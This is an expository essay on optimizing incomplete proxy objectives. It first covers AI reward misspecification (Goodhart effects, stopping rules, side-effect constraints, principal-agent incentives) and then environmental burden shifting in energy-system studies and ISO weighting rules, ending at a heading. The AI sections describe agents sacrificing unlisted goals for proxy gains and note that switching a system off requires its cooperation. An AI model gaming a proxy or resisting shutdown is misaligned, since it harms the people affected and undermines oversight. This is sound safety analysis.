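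Even a complete list of goals can cause harm if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. For example, a restaurant agent whose goals include both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Such a proxy can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including the one people like least.

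In Neth's example, a robot that maximizes 4x + y ends at x = 4 and y = 2, which is exactly as good as its start at (3, 3). With any higher weight on happiness, it ends up worse than where it started, and with a weight of 19 it reaches the same corner as the robot that ignored beauty altogether. A moderate error in the weights does less damage here than leaving an attribute out. Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and say that their results don't show how likely training is to produce one.

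### Stopping in time

These theorems all concern the final state. They don't specify how quickly a robot reaches it, and a robot that stops early may do a lot of good. In the first run, stopping at any point before x = 4 would have left the world better off than at the start, and the best stopping point was x = 3.58.

We can calculate those points only because we know the utility function. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate them in advance for real AI systems. They draw on other researchers' proofs, which cover particular families of probability distributions, about the difference between the proxy and the true goal. If extreme values of this difference are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, more optimization keeps helping. As they become more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. To apply these results, a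 designer would need to know how the difference is distributed, which requires having the true goal in mathematical form. A designer who had that wouldn't need the proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimize general-purpose systems. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for such systems, but this is their judgement and doesn't follow from the proofs.

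Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to let the robot work until utility starts to fall, then stop it and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult. Harm may take a long time to appear, as with mine tailings. If utility falls, the cause may be a drought or somebody else's actions. With an AI system, the rule also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

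### Holding everything else constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more direct remedy, in which the robot may change only the listed attributes and must hold every unlisted one at its starting value. The proxy objective is then the true utility function with the unlisted attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Starting at (3, 3), a robot that must keep beauty at 3 raises happiness to 3.58 and stops. The resulting utility is 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64, and the designer does not have to decide how much beauty is worth.

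But the robot has to know what to hold constant. The designer left beauty off the list because it was hard to measure, and a robot that can't measure beauty can't keep it at 3. In other cases the designer never thought of the attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is fundamentally difficult. Side-effect measures are an attempt to avoid this difficulty by penalizing change in general.

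The other remedy in the paper is to let a person revise the list while the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might ruin an unlisted attribute for a negligible gain in a listed one, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which changes the world no more than its gain in the proxy requires. If the person lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities, an efficient robot improves utility as long as its changes are small, because it moves resources to where they do more good. For example, at x = 2 and y = 3.5, moving a small amount of resources from beauty to happiness adds 2.8 times as much happiness as it takes away in beauty.

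The sensitivities change as the robot works, so the person has to keep updating the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that one version of this procedure leads to the best state. In that version, the person lists the most and least sensitive attributes at each step, and the robot holds all the others constant. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

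### Protecting only some of the attributes

A more realistic designer knows about some of the unlisted attributes and protects those. Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Neth works through such a case, so the following example is invented. It adds a third attribute, z, to Neth's constraint:

2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24

Utility is x + y + z, and the world starts with 3 of each attribute, which uses up all the resources. The robot has to raise x to 3.5. This takes about 3.3 more units of resources, which have to come from y, z or both.

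| | x | y | z | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| y and z share the cost equally | 3.5 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8.83 |
| The designer protects y | 3.5 | 3 | 2.23 | 8.73 |

Protecting y more than doubles the fall in z, from 0.33 to 0.77, and leaves the total lower than it would be without protection. It shifts y's share of the burden to z. The total is lower because each further cut to an attribute frees fewer resources. Cutting z from 3 to 2 frees four units, but cutting it from 2 to 1 frees only two, so taking a little from both attributes lowers the total less than freeing the same resources from one.

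The result depends on how much y matters relative to z. Protecting y is worthwhile if it matters more than about 1.3 times as much as z. The comparison also assumes the least harmful case for the unprotected robot, in which it reaches the target by taking equally from y and z. Nothing in the proxy objective favours that split. The robot might have taken everything from z, and then protecting y would have changed nothing.

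Whether partial protection helps or backfires depends mostly on whether the robot has a fixed target. Suppose the robot instead pushes x as high as it can, and all the floors are zero. Without protection, y and z both fall to zero and x reaches 4.46, which is also the total. If the designer protects y, only z falls to zero, x reaches 3.91 and the total is 6.91. Partial protection is therefore valuable when the robot keeps increasing x without a target, because it also limits how far x can rise. It can backfire when the robot must deliver a fixed amount, as a supplier must when the law requires a certain share of alternative fuel.

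### Teachers and builders

Economists studied a similar problem thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward some of the work. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure. Both effects are possible, because a bonus affects how teachers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

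Attention plays the same role in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model as resources do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. If the owner pays a bonus for speed, the builder puts all their attention into speed and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the builder still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. The builder also doesn't mind how to divide that work between speed and care, and so follows the owner's instructions. The best contract therefore includes no bonus, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

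The fixed wage has no obvious counterpart for a robot, because a robot that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to optimize. Other parts of the model carry over better. When one task is measurable and the other isn't, the best bonus for the measurable task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable and unmeasurable tasks, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasurable task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the measurable one. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. The bonus may even be negative, meaning that the employer should discourage a useful activity. The best bonus is larger if the tasks support each other, which makes C₁₂ negative, because rewarding the measurable task also promotes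 the unmeasurable one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for the theory in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's pay at most a tenth of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also gain if the restaurant becomes more valuable over the years, which gives them a reason to look after the business that competes with the reward for sales. A manager with a large sales bonus would lack that reason. The pattern fits the theory, though it could have other explanations.

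Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their setup a principal-agent problem and cite economists' work on incomplete contracts, but do not cite Holmstrom and Milgrom. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the connection by comparing the problem of specifying rewards for AI with the problem employers face when they can't fully observe an employee's actions.

### When nothing shifts

The proof of Theorem 1 fails if its assumptions do, and several of them often fail in practice.

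An agent can improve a listed attribute without harming anything else if the world starts with unused resources. From the start at (2, 2), happiness can double before beauty has to fall. Similarly, a factory that wastes heat can burn less fuel and make as much as before. The robot must also be efficient, since the proxy objective gives it no reason to use the spare resources before it damages something, and it must stop when they run out. A target can make it stop in time. From (3, 3), a robot that only has to raise happiness to 3.5 needs 19.3 of the 20 units and can leave beauty alone.

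Burdens also don't shift between attributes that don't share resources, because lowering one frees nothing that the other could use. Employers can deliberately separate tasks in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second worker with weaker incentives. A school could have one teacher for basic skills, who is paid a bonus for test scores, and another for creative thinking, who gets no bonus. This works only where the tasks can be separated, and it is harder to separate a farm and a town that draw on the same river.

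Optimizing a listed attribute can protect an unlisted one that it depends on. If a machine produces less when nobody maintains it, an agent that maximizes output over a long enough period will maintain it, even though maintenance is not in its objective. In such cases, more of one attribute does not leave less for the others, contrary to the usual assumption. This protection lasts only while output depends on maintenance, and an agent with a short horizon may still run the machine down.

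Finally, the agent may be too weak to drive any attribute to its minimum, or other forces may counteract it. Neth warns against relying on this, since outside changes are just as likely to make matters worse. It is safer to find out whether a system has unused resources and which of its attributes rise and fall together. For energy systems, modellers can test this by minimizing one indicator and recording how the others change.

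## When improving one indicator improves or worsens the others

Researchers have used two methods to study whether environmental indicators rise and fall together. Some score thousands of existing products and check whether those with small carbon footprints also do little harm of other kinds. Others use a computer model to redesign a whole energy system to minimize one indicator, then record how the others change. A correlation among existing products may not hold for the new designs an optimizer produces, though people often cite the two kinds of result together.

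When an indicator that nobody targeted improves, analysts call the improvement a co-benefit. Co-benefits are common enough that some researchers have defended judging products by their carbon footprint alone.

### One indicator or many

Fossil fuel use is the main reason to expect indicators to improve or worsen together. Burning coal or oil releases carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and fine particles together, so a product that takes a lot of fossil energy to make tends to score badly on climate, acidification and human health. Huijbregts, Rombouts and colleagues (2006) tested this on 1,218 products. In every product group except waste treatment, fossil energy use explained between 46 and 100 per cent of the variation in most impact categories. They suggested using fossil energy use as a screening indicator.

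Ten years later, Zoran Steinmann's team looked for the smallest set of indicators that preserved most of the differences in how products ranked. According to the magazine ChemistryViews, the team scored 976 products on 135 indicators. Six indicators accounted for about 92 per cent of the variance in rankings. They covered climate change, ozone depletion, acidification and eutrophication together, toxicity on land, toxicity in the sea, and land use. Energy demand alone accounted for 78.4 per cent, so using six indicators instead of one would explain only about 14 percentage points more of the variance.

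Steinmann, Schipper and colleagues (2017), in *Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage*, tried to predict damage to human health and biodiversity from four simple footprints: fossil energy, raw materials, land and water. Together, the footprints accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in each kind of damage. Health damage correlated mainly with energy use, and biodiversity damage with energy and land use.

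The agreement is weaker in a database that covers whole economies. In *Headline Environmental Indicators Revisited with the Global Multi-Regional Input-Output Database EXIOBASE* (2018), the footprints for materials, land, water and carbon captured only 59.9 per cent of the variance in rankings. This set has carbon in place of energy, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the share of variance that a few indicators capture clearly depends on what the analyst compares.

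Weidema, Thrane and colleagues (2008), in *Carbon Footprint*, defended the single indicator on practical grounds. Companies and campaigners had taken up the carbon footprint without much help from researchers, whereas full assessments were complicated and often gave no clear answer. They also pointed out that carbon emissions and other harms can be physically linked. Fishing gear dragged along the seabed damages the habitat, and the friction makes the boat burn more fuel. They argued that even if decisions based on a carbon footprint went in the right direction only 80 per cent of the time, using it would still be better than having no indicator.

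The 80 per cent figure is a supposition, and few people who object to relying on carbon alone would prefer to measure nothing. Weidema and colleagues named biofuels as an exception, because their low carbon footprint can hide pressure on rainforests. This exception is a problem for their argument, because a policy that rewards low carbon footprints would favour biofuels. Such a policy may therefore go wrong much more often than a random sample of products would suggest.

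In *Limitations of Carbon Footprint as Indicator of Environmental Sustainability*, Laurent, Olsen and Hauschild (2012) compared the carbon footprints of about 4,000 products with 13 other impact scores. Some impacts, notably those of toxic emissions, often did not vary with carbon footprint. They warned that companies that optimize their products to look "green" on carbon alone could shift the problem to other impacts.

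### How the amount of product changes the answer

The correlations in that data set were fairly high. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the products, was 0.7 to 0.8 between the carbon footprint and every other category except land use. It was below 0.7 for energy products and above 0.94 for infrastructure. *The uncertainty of using carbon footprint as a predictor* (Heijungs, Yang and Laurent, April 2026) returned to the same 3,953 products and argued that correlation is the wrong method for the question.

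They object that the amount of each product is arbitrary in a database, yet it scales all the product's impact scores. The data set lists aluminium by the kilogram, electricity by the megajoule and barges by the piece. An analyst could just as well list aluminium by the tonne, which would multiply all its scores by a thousand and move its point on the graph.

Three imaginary products show how much this can matter:

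| Product | Climate score | Toxicity score | Toxicity ÷ climate | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 kg | 1 | 3 | 3 | 71.6° |
| B, 1 kg | 2 | 2 | 1 | 45° |
| C, 1 kg | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 18.4° |
| C, 100 kg | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 18.4° |

With one kilogram of each product, the correlation between climate and toxicity is −1, so the products that are better for the climate are more toxic. If the database lists C by the hundred kilograms, the correlation rises to 0.9999 and the rank correlation rises from −1 to 0.5, even though the products are the same. Mixing large and small amounts tends to make indicators appear to agree, because a large amount of almost anything has large impacts of every kind.

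Comparing everything by the kilogram does not solve the problem. Steinmann and colleagues did this in 2017, but Heijungs (2017) pointed out in a published comment on their paper that the health damage per kilogram still ranged from two billionths of a year of healthy life for water to 0.06 years for rhodium, a thirty-million-fold difference. Heijungs compared this with predicting countries' carbon dioxide emissions from their gross domestic product. The prediction works well if the sample includes both Honduras and Brazil, because a big country has higher emissions and a higher gross domestic product, but the result is very different per head.

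Heijungs also used the four footprints to estimate the health damage of each of the 976 products. The estimates ranged from about a thirtieth to 28 times the value in the full damage model. For many pairs of products, the estimates reversed the full model's ranking of which was worse. After Heijungs rescaled every product to use one megajoule of energy, the standard deviation of health damage was more than three times the mean. This test is a little unfair to Steinmann and colleagues, since products with equal energy use can still differ in the other three footprints. The errors for individual products are harder to dismiss because those estimates used all four footprints.

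### An angle instead of a correlation

Heijungs, Yang and Laurent avoid the problem of amounts by looking only at the ratio of two scores. In the table, the ratio for C is the same for one kilogram and for a hundred. If all products have nearly the same ratio of toxicity to carbon, a carbon score is enough to predict toxicity. Ratios become enormous when the carbon score is close to zero, however, so Heijungs and colleagues turn each one into an angle:

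θ = arctan(other score ÷ carbon score)

It helps to picture each product as an arrow of length one that points in the direction θ. The average of all the arrows is another arrow, with a length R, and the circular variance V measures how far it falls short of one:

R = √((mean of sin θ)² + (mean of cos θ)²)

V = 1 − R

If all the arrows point the same way, V is 0. For the three imaginary products it is 0.07, whatever the amount of C. When both scores are positive, the arrows all lie within a quarter circle and can't cancel out, so even arrows spread evenly across it have a V of only about 0.10. At that level, a carbon score is almost useless for predicting the other score. Heijungs and colleagues put the threshold for reasonably accurate predictions at about 0.001.

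None of the sixteen categories came close to it:

| Impact category | Ordinary correlation with carbon | Rank correlation | Circular variance V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.016 |
| Ecotoxicity in water, acute | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.023 |
| Ecotoxicity in soil, chronic | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.035 |
| Ecotoxicity in water, chronic | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.041 |
| Land use | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.056 |
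| Aquatic eutrophication, nitrogen | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.089 |
| Terrestrial eutrophication | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.093 |
| Ozone formation, harm to vegetation | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.094 |
| Ozone formation, harm to people | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.112 |
| Acidification | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.140 |
| Respiratory effects of inorganic substances | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.141 |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.164 |
| Human toxicity, cancer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.176 |
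| Resource depletion | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.177 |
| Human toxicity, other | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.180 |
| Aquatic eutrophication, phosphorus | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.200 |

V exceeds even 0.10 in half the categories. This can happen when arrows bunch at both ends of the quarter circle, or when they point outside it, as they do for crops whose carbon footprint is negative because the plants absorb carbon dioxide. The 488 infrastructure products had looked like the best case for relying on carbon, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between carbon and phosphorus eutrophication, but their V was 0.05, fifty times the threshold.

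The correlation between land use and carbon depends heavily on the statistic used. It is 0.10 on the raw scores, 0.63 by rank and 0.96 on the logarithms of the scores.

The angle has its own weakness, which Heijungs and colleagues do not discuss. It depends on the unit of each indicator. If the analyst measures toxicity in a unit a thousand times smaller, the ratios for A, B and C become 3,000, 1,000 and 333, and all three arrows point almost straight up. V falls from 0.07 to less than a millionth, so carbon now seems to predict toxicity almost perfectly. The order of the categories in the table may therefore partly reflect their units, and a fixed threshold of 0.001 means little unless the analyst also fixes the units. Ordinary correlation doesn't depend on the units but, unlike the angle, it changes with the amount of each product.

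The predictions for individual products are better evidence. Acidification has a correlation of 0.98 with carbon on a logarithmic scale, but a logarithmic regression predicted acidification to within 10 per cent for only 11.6 per cent of products, and to within 50 per cent for 50.9 per cent. The angle-based method did somewhat worse, at 6.3 and 41.5 per cent. Regression on the raw scores failed completely, despite a correlation of 0.96. It predicted the same acidification score, 876, for a kilogram of potatoes, a kilogram of aluminium and three other products, none of which had a true score above 0.002. The largest items in the data set presumably determined the regression line.

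Indicators can be highly correlated across a sample and still lead to bad choices between close substitutes. The acidification scores in the sample span about 18 orders of magnitude, so an error of 50 per cent matters little when comparing products as different as a barge and a potato. But most assessments compare close substitutes, such as two fuels or two carrier bags, and an error of that size can easily reverse their ranking.

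### Minimizing carbon in Switzerland

Even an exact measure of how carbon emissions correlate with other indicators across existing products would not show what happens to those indicators when somebody minimizes carbon, because doing so can change the mix of technologies that produced the correlation. Studies of energy systems test the effects of minimizing carbon more directly.

Schnidrig and colleagues required their model to meet Switzerland's 2020 demand for electricity, heat and transport from domestic energy sources, without nuclear power. They first minimized six objectives one at a time: cost, carbon footprint, use of fossil and nuclear energy, water scarcity, remaining damage to human health, and remaining damage to ecosystems. Remaining damage excludes climate and water impacts, which have their own indicators.

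Minimizing carbon reduced the carbon footprint by 81 per cent compared with the real system of 2020. It also cut cost by 34 per cent and the other environmental indicators by 35 to 53 per cent. Minimizing cost reduced the carbon footprint by 65 per cent but increased remaining ecosystem damage by 7 per cent.

The paper's discussion doesn't quite match these results. Schnidrig and colleagues write that minimizing carbon slightly increases the remaining damage to health and ecosystems, and in their conclusion they call these increases marginal burden shifts. If they are comparing with 2020, this contradicts their results, in which both kinds of damage fell by at least 35 per cent. More likely, they are comparing with other optimized systems, such as the one that minimizes health damage, which would be consistent with the results. They also write that burdens shift between the optimal solutions,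 which supports this reading. But they add that every optimization reduced environmental impacts compared with 2020, which doesn't fit the 7 per cent rise in ecosystem damage when they minimized cost.

Whether minimizing carbon shifts a burden can depend entirely on the starting point. Imagine six ways to heat a town:

| Design | Climate score | Land score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
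| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 2 |

Designs D, E and F form the frontier, where neither score can improve without the other getting worse. Designs A, B and C are wasteful, since D is better than each of them on both climate and land. A planner who minimizes the climate score will choose E. Switching to E from A lowers the land score from 10 to 6, which is a co-benefit, but switching from D raises it from 4 to 6, which shifts a burden from climate to land.

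Across all six designs, the correlation between the two scores is 0.6. It is positive because waste raises both scores, but it would mislead a planner who starts from D. Some side-effect measures for AI agents use random extra goals to detect harms nobody listed. These measures could mislead in the same way, because goals that are usually harmed together may not be once an agent optimizes hard.

Schnidrig and colleagues explain their co-benefits similarly. They describe current energy systems as far from optimal, so improving one environmental indicator need not harm another. But their comparison probably exaggerates how far from optimal the current system is, because the 2020 system consists of equipment that already existed, while the model could install 20 gigawatts of wind turbines, the full technical potential, in every optimized system.

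### Five hundred mixed runs

To explore the frontier between the six extremes, Schnidrig and colleagues ran the model another 500 times. In each run it minimized cost while keeping every environmental indicator below a cap. They set the caps at random:

cap = ω × highest score + (1 − ω) × lowest score

The highest and lowest scores come from the single-objective runs, and ω is a random number between 0 and 1. If an indicator ranges from 20 to 60, for example, an ω of 0.25 gives a cap of 30.

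The environmental indicators mostly moved together on the frontier. Across the 500 runs, remaining health damage correlated positively with fossil and nuclear energy use (0.95) and remaining ecosystem damage (0.71), and more weakly with carbon and water. The main conflict was with cost, which correlated negatively with water scarcity (−0.82), fossil and nuclear energy use (−0.73) and health damage (−0.65).

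Money has the same role here as shared resources in the theory of partial objectives. A run with tight caps produces a more expensive system, and the extra spending can reduce several kinds of harm at once. This is consistent with the example of the town, which did not include cost. If two systems on the frontier cost the same, one can be better on some environmental indicator only if it is worse on another. A government with a fixed budget would therefore find fewer co-benefits than the correlations suggest.

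Schnidrig and colleagues warn against reading too much into these correlations. Runs with new river hydropower tended to use less fossil and nuclear energy, for instance, but that holds only among the optimal systems in the sample and doesn't show that more hydropower always has this effect. The model also used a global average for water scarcity, so the water results penalize hydropower in a country where water is rarely scarce.

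### Power in the United States

In *Life cycle burden-shifting in energy systems designed to minimize greenhouse gas emissions* (2019), Algunaibet and Guillén-Gosálbez compared American power systems under various carbon limits with the cheapest possible system. They sorted each environmental impact by whether the limits led to no, partial or total burden shifting. These three categories are more informative than a yes-or-no classification because an impact can rise over part of the range of carbon limits and fall over the rest.

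Limits in line with the Paris Agreement's 2 °C target shifted burdens, partially or totally, to as many as eight impacts, while those in line with 1.5 °C did so for three. The stricter target led to fewer shifts, probably because it favours a different mix of power stations rather than simply more of the same ones. The effects of a stricter target therefore can't be inferred from the 2 °C results alone.

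Algunaibet and Guillén-Gosálbez also measured how severe the shifts were, using elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. In the worst case, damage rose by 1.64 per cent for every one per cent that the carbon limits added to the cost of the system.

Much of the apparent conflict between the Swiss and American results may come from their different starting points. Schnidrig and colleagues measured change from a real system with plenty of room for improvement, whereas Algunaibet and Guillén-Gosálbez measured it from an optimized one. The countries, technologies and indicators also differ, so the two studies can't show how much of the difference is due to the starting point.

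### Net zero in Germany

Improving one indicator does not guarantee co-benefits, even when the existing system is wasteful. Shu and colleagues modelled how Germany could supply its electricity, heating and private transport with net-zero operational greenhouse gas emissions. Compared with the existing system, as many as 7 of 16 impact categories got worse, and the depletion of minerals and metals rose up to fourfold.

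When an energy system burns a lot of fossil fuel, replacing that fuel simultaneously reduces the different harms it causes. It does not free up copper or lithium, because the old system used comparatively little of them and the new one needs metal for turbines, batteries and cables. Co-benefits are therefore most likely for indicators that share a cause with the target. The designs also differed, and Shu and colleagues found that capturing and storing more carbon dioxide could reduce burden shifting.

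A fourfold increase sounds alarming, but it may be harmless if the starting level was very low. Shu, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Designing Sector-Coupled Energy Systems Within Planetary Boundaries*, therefore compared the German designs with the planetary boundaries. A national energy system can't have a whole global limit to itself, so they gave it a share:

limit for the system = global limit × Germany's share of the world's population × the energy system's share of Germany's impacts in 2016

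They tested three designs for 2045. The cheapest could store as much carbon dioxide as it needed, another stored as little as possible, and the third was a compromise. All three beat the 2016 system in at least six of nine categories, with climate impacts falling by 90 per cent and land impacts by 57 per cent.

The limits give planners reason to worry about the increase in nitrogen impacts but not the increase in freshwater use, a difference that a simple list of increases would not show. In the design with the least storage, freshwater use rose but stayed within its limit. Impacts on the nitrogen cycle rose in every design and exceeded the limit by a factor of 4.2 on average, mainly because of electric cars, synthetic methane production and building insulation.

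In the test, two of the three designs exceeded the climate limit even though their operation had net-zero emissions, because making the new equipment releases greenhouse gases too.

These verdicts depend heavily on how the analyst divides the global limits. When Shu and colleagues used Germany's share of world economic output instead of its share of the population, the allowance quadrupled, and the cheapest design seemed to fit within every boundary they modelled. The last factor in the formula is also debatable, since it gives the largest allowances to the sectors that did the most damage in 2016. There is no planetary boundary for minerals and metals, so the test can't show whether the fourfold increase in that category matters. The test also leaves out synthetic chemicals, because the method had no numbers for them.

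In *Life cycle optimization of sustainable energy systems within planetary boundaries*, Algunaibet (2021) examined pathways for the world's power sector up to 2100. Few would stay within the limits for all human activities combined, and all would exceed the power sector's share of those limits. Algunaibet also found that meeting the Paris Agreement could bring environmental savings beyond the climate, but that the greatest benefits came from optimizing the cost of electricity together with the cost of its environmental damage.

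### Europe's gas crisis

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union had to change its energy supply quickly. The European Commission's REPowerEU plan aimed to replace Russian gas, at first by importing more liquefied gas, turning down thermostats, installing heat pumps and keeping coal and nuclear power stations open longer. The target was a quantity of imports, so any environmental effect was a side effect.

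In *Environmental impacts of restructuring the EU's natural gas supply and consumption*, Santos, Istrate and colleagues (2025) estimated the first-year effects of these short-term measures. Greenhouse gas emissions would have fallen by about 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change given the uncertainty in the data. Burning more coal would have added 62 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but the other measures would have saved slightly more. Ozone depletion would have fallen by 12 per cent, while eight other impact categories would have clearly worsened, mostly because of coal.

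Santos and colleagues also compared the impacts with ecological limits, which they scaled to the EU's population. The categories that rose most were not the ones closest to their limits:

| Impact category | Change under the plan | Share of the EU's limit that the gas sector would use |
|---|---|---|
| Ionizing radiation | +351% | negligible |
| Freshwater eutrophication | +290% | 3% |
| Acidification | +88% | 2% |
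| Particulate matter | +19% | 16% |

Radiation rose most because the gas sector had caused so little of it before. Particulate matter rose least of the four but came closest to its limit. The sector's carbon dioxide emissions hardly changed, but they would have been about four times the EU's entire yearly budget for limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Santos and colleagues caution that a shift can be harmful even when the impact is a small share of its limit, as with nitrate in a river.

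In practice, emissions fell by 8.6 per cent in the first year of the crisis, largely because people and companies used less energy. But freshwater eutrophication rose by 66 per cent, and several other burdens increased as Europe burned more coal and oil.

Of the replacements for gas that Santos and colleagues tested, only saving energy improved every category. This co-benefit needs a qualification, because only some of the savings came from better equipment, which provides the same service with less fuel. Others came from a mild winter, colder homes and factories that cut production. When a factory produces less, the functional unit has changed, and none of the sixteen categories covers the lost output or the discomfort of a cold house.

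The other replacements all involved trade-offs of widely varying size. If wind power had replaced the gas that the plan meant to replace with coal, emissions would have fallen by 14 per cent, and particulate matter would have fallen by about 4 per cent instead of rising by 19. Freshwater eutrophication would still have risen, but by 35 per cent instead of 290.

Santos and colleagues finally used a model to find the mix of replacements that minimized the gas sector's average share of the ecological limits. To save 50 billion cubic metres of gas a year, the best option was wind power, which lowered the average from 38 to 30 per cent. For three times that saving, the best mix also included heat pumps and plants that burn biomass, and the average fell to 25 per cent. Unlike a pure carbon target, this kind of optimization includes the other categories, but it can still increase harm in one category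 to reduce it in another. Using an average also gives a percentage point of the land limit the same weight as a percentage point of the climate limit, which is itself a choice.

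## Combining many indicators into one verdict

Averaging is only one way to turn a list of scores into a decision. Other rules can produce a different winner from the same scores, and the rules differ mainly in whether a gain in one category can offset a loss in another.

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two products that do the same job. Product A scores 100 on climate and 8 on toxicity, and product B scores 120 and 4. Neither is better in both categories, so switching from either one to the other shifts a burden.

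### Weighted sums

The usual rule is a weighted sum. The analyst normalizes each score by its reference total, multiplies the result by a weight and adds up the products:

single score = sum over all categories of (weight × score ÷ reference total)

Give both categories a weight of 1, and let the reference totals be 1,000 for climate and 100 for toxicity:

- A: 100 ÷ 1,000 + 8 ÷ 100 = 0.18
- B: 120 ÷ 1,000 + 4 ÷ 100 = 0.16

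B has the lower score and wins. Now suppose a better survey finds four times as much toxic pollution in the region, so that the toxicity total is 400:

- A: 100 ÷ 1,000 + 8 ÷ 400 = 0.12
- B: 120 ÷ 1,000 + 4 ÷ 400 = 0.13

A wins, although neither product has changed and nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

This happens because the reference totals and the weights together determine how many climate points count as much as one toxicity point. The number is 10 with the first pair of totals and 2.5 with the second. Choosing B over A adds 20 climate points and removes 4 toxicity points, so B gets the better overall score whenever a toxicity point counts for more than 5 climate points, which is true for any toxicity total below 200.

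Dividing by existing totals also makes each extra unit of toxic pollution count for less in a region that already has more of it. For this reason, corn ethanol's score in its worst category shrank when Kim and colleagues filled the gaps in the American eutrophication total. Dividing by a safe limit instead, as Santos and colleagues did for Europe's gas supply, avoids this problem.

### Rules that restrict the trade

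Four other rules give these verdicts on A and B:

| Rule | Winner | Can a gain in one category pay for a loss in another? |
|---|---|---|
| The worst category decides | A | Not if the loss is in the worst category |
| Limits of 110 for climate and 10 for toxicity | A | Only within the limits |
| Limits of 130 for climate and 5 for toxicity | B | Only within the limits |
| Climate first, then toxicity | A | A climate gain can pay for any toxicity loss, but never the reverse |
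| Toxicity first, then climate | B | A toxicity gain can pay for any climate loss, but never the reverse |
| No single score | Neither | The reader decides |

The worst-category rule compares each product's highest normalized score. Climate is the worst category for both products, at 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B, so A wins with either toxicity total. Because only the worst category counts, A's toxicity could rise from 8 to 40 with the total of 400 without changing its result.

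Limits need no weights, but someone has to set them. If both products pass or both fail, the buyer needs another rule to choose between them.

A strict order of priority is the opposite extreme from a weighted sum. If climate comes first, a product with a climate score of 100 beats one with 100.1, however toxic the first product is. Few people want that, so a common refinement is to add slack. The buyer keeps every option within, say, 25 points of the best climate score and then picks the least toxic, which is B. With 10 points of slack, only A remains.

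The last approach is to publish the list of indicator results without combining them. An analyst can still discard any product that is worse than another in every category, but this rarely leaves only one product.

### The ISO rule on public comparisons

ISO 14044 permits weighting for some purposes but states that weighting steps "are not scientifically based". It advises analysts to try several sets of weights and reference totals, and to keep the unweighted scores available. It bans weighting in any study that supports a comparative assertion meant for the public, which is an environmental claim that one product is better than, or equal to, a competing product with the same function.

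A study used to advertise one product as greener than another has to compare them one impact category at a time. Even then, the impact scores can't be the only basis for a claim of overall superiority. A manufacturer may therefore use a weighted score to choose between two designs, but not to advertise the chosen design as greener.

In 2022, ISO published a specification on normalization and weighting. It recommends no particular method, because all of them rest on value choices. NIST, the agency whose weights Yang and colleagues applied to ethanol, takes a similar approach in its assessment tool, BEES Online. NIST offers several sets of weights to help users interpret their results, but directs anyone who wants to make an environmental claim to the unweighted results.

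The argument for the ban is that a company could choose its weights after seeing its scores. The maker of B needs only to argue that a toxicity point is worth more than 5 climate points, and the maker of A that it is worth less. Unless one product is better in every category, each company can find weights that favour its own.

The argument against the ban is that somebody has to weigh the categories eventually. A shopper who reads sixteen scores and buys the product with the smallest carbon footprint has given climate a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. The ban keeps the company's judgement out of the comparison, but the shopper then has to judge with less information. Publishing results under several sets of weights would help more, but the ban rules that out too.

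### The EU's weights

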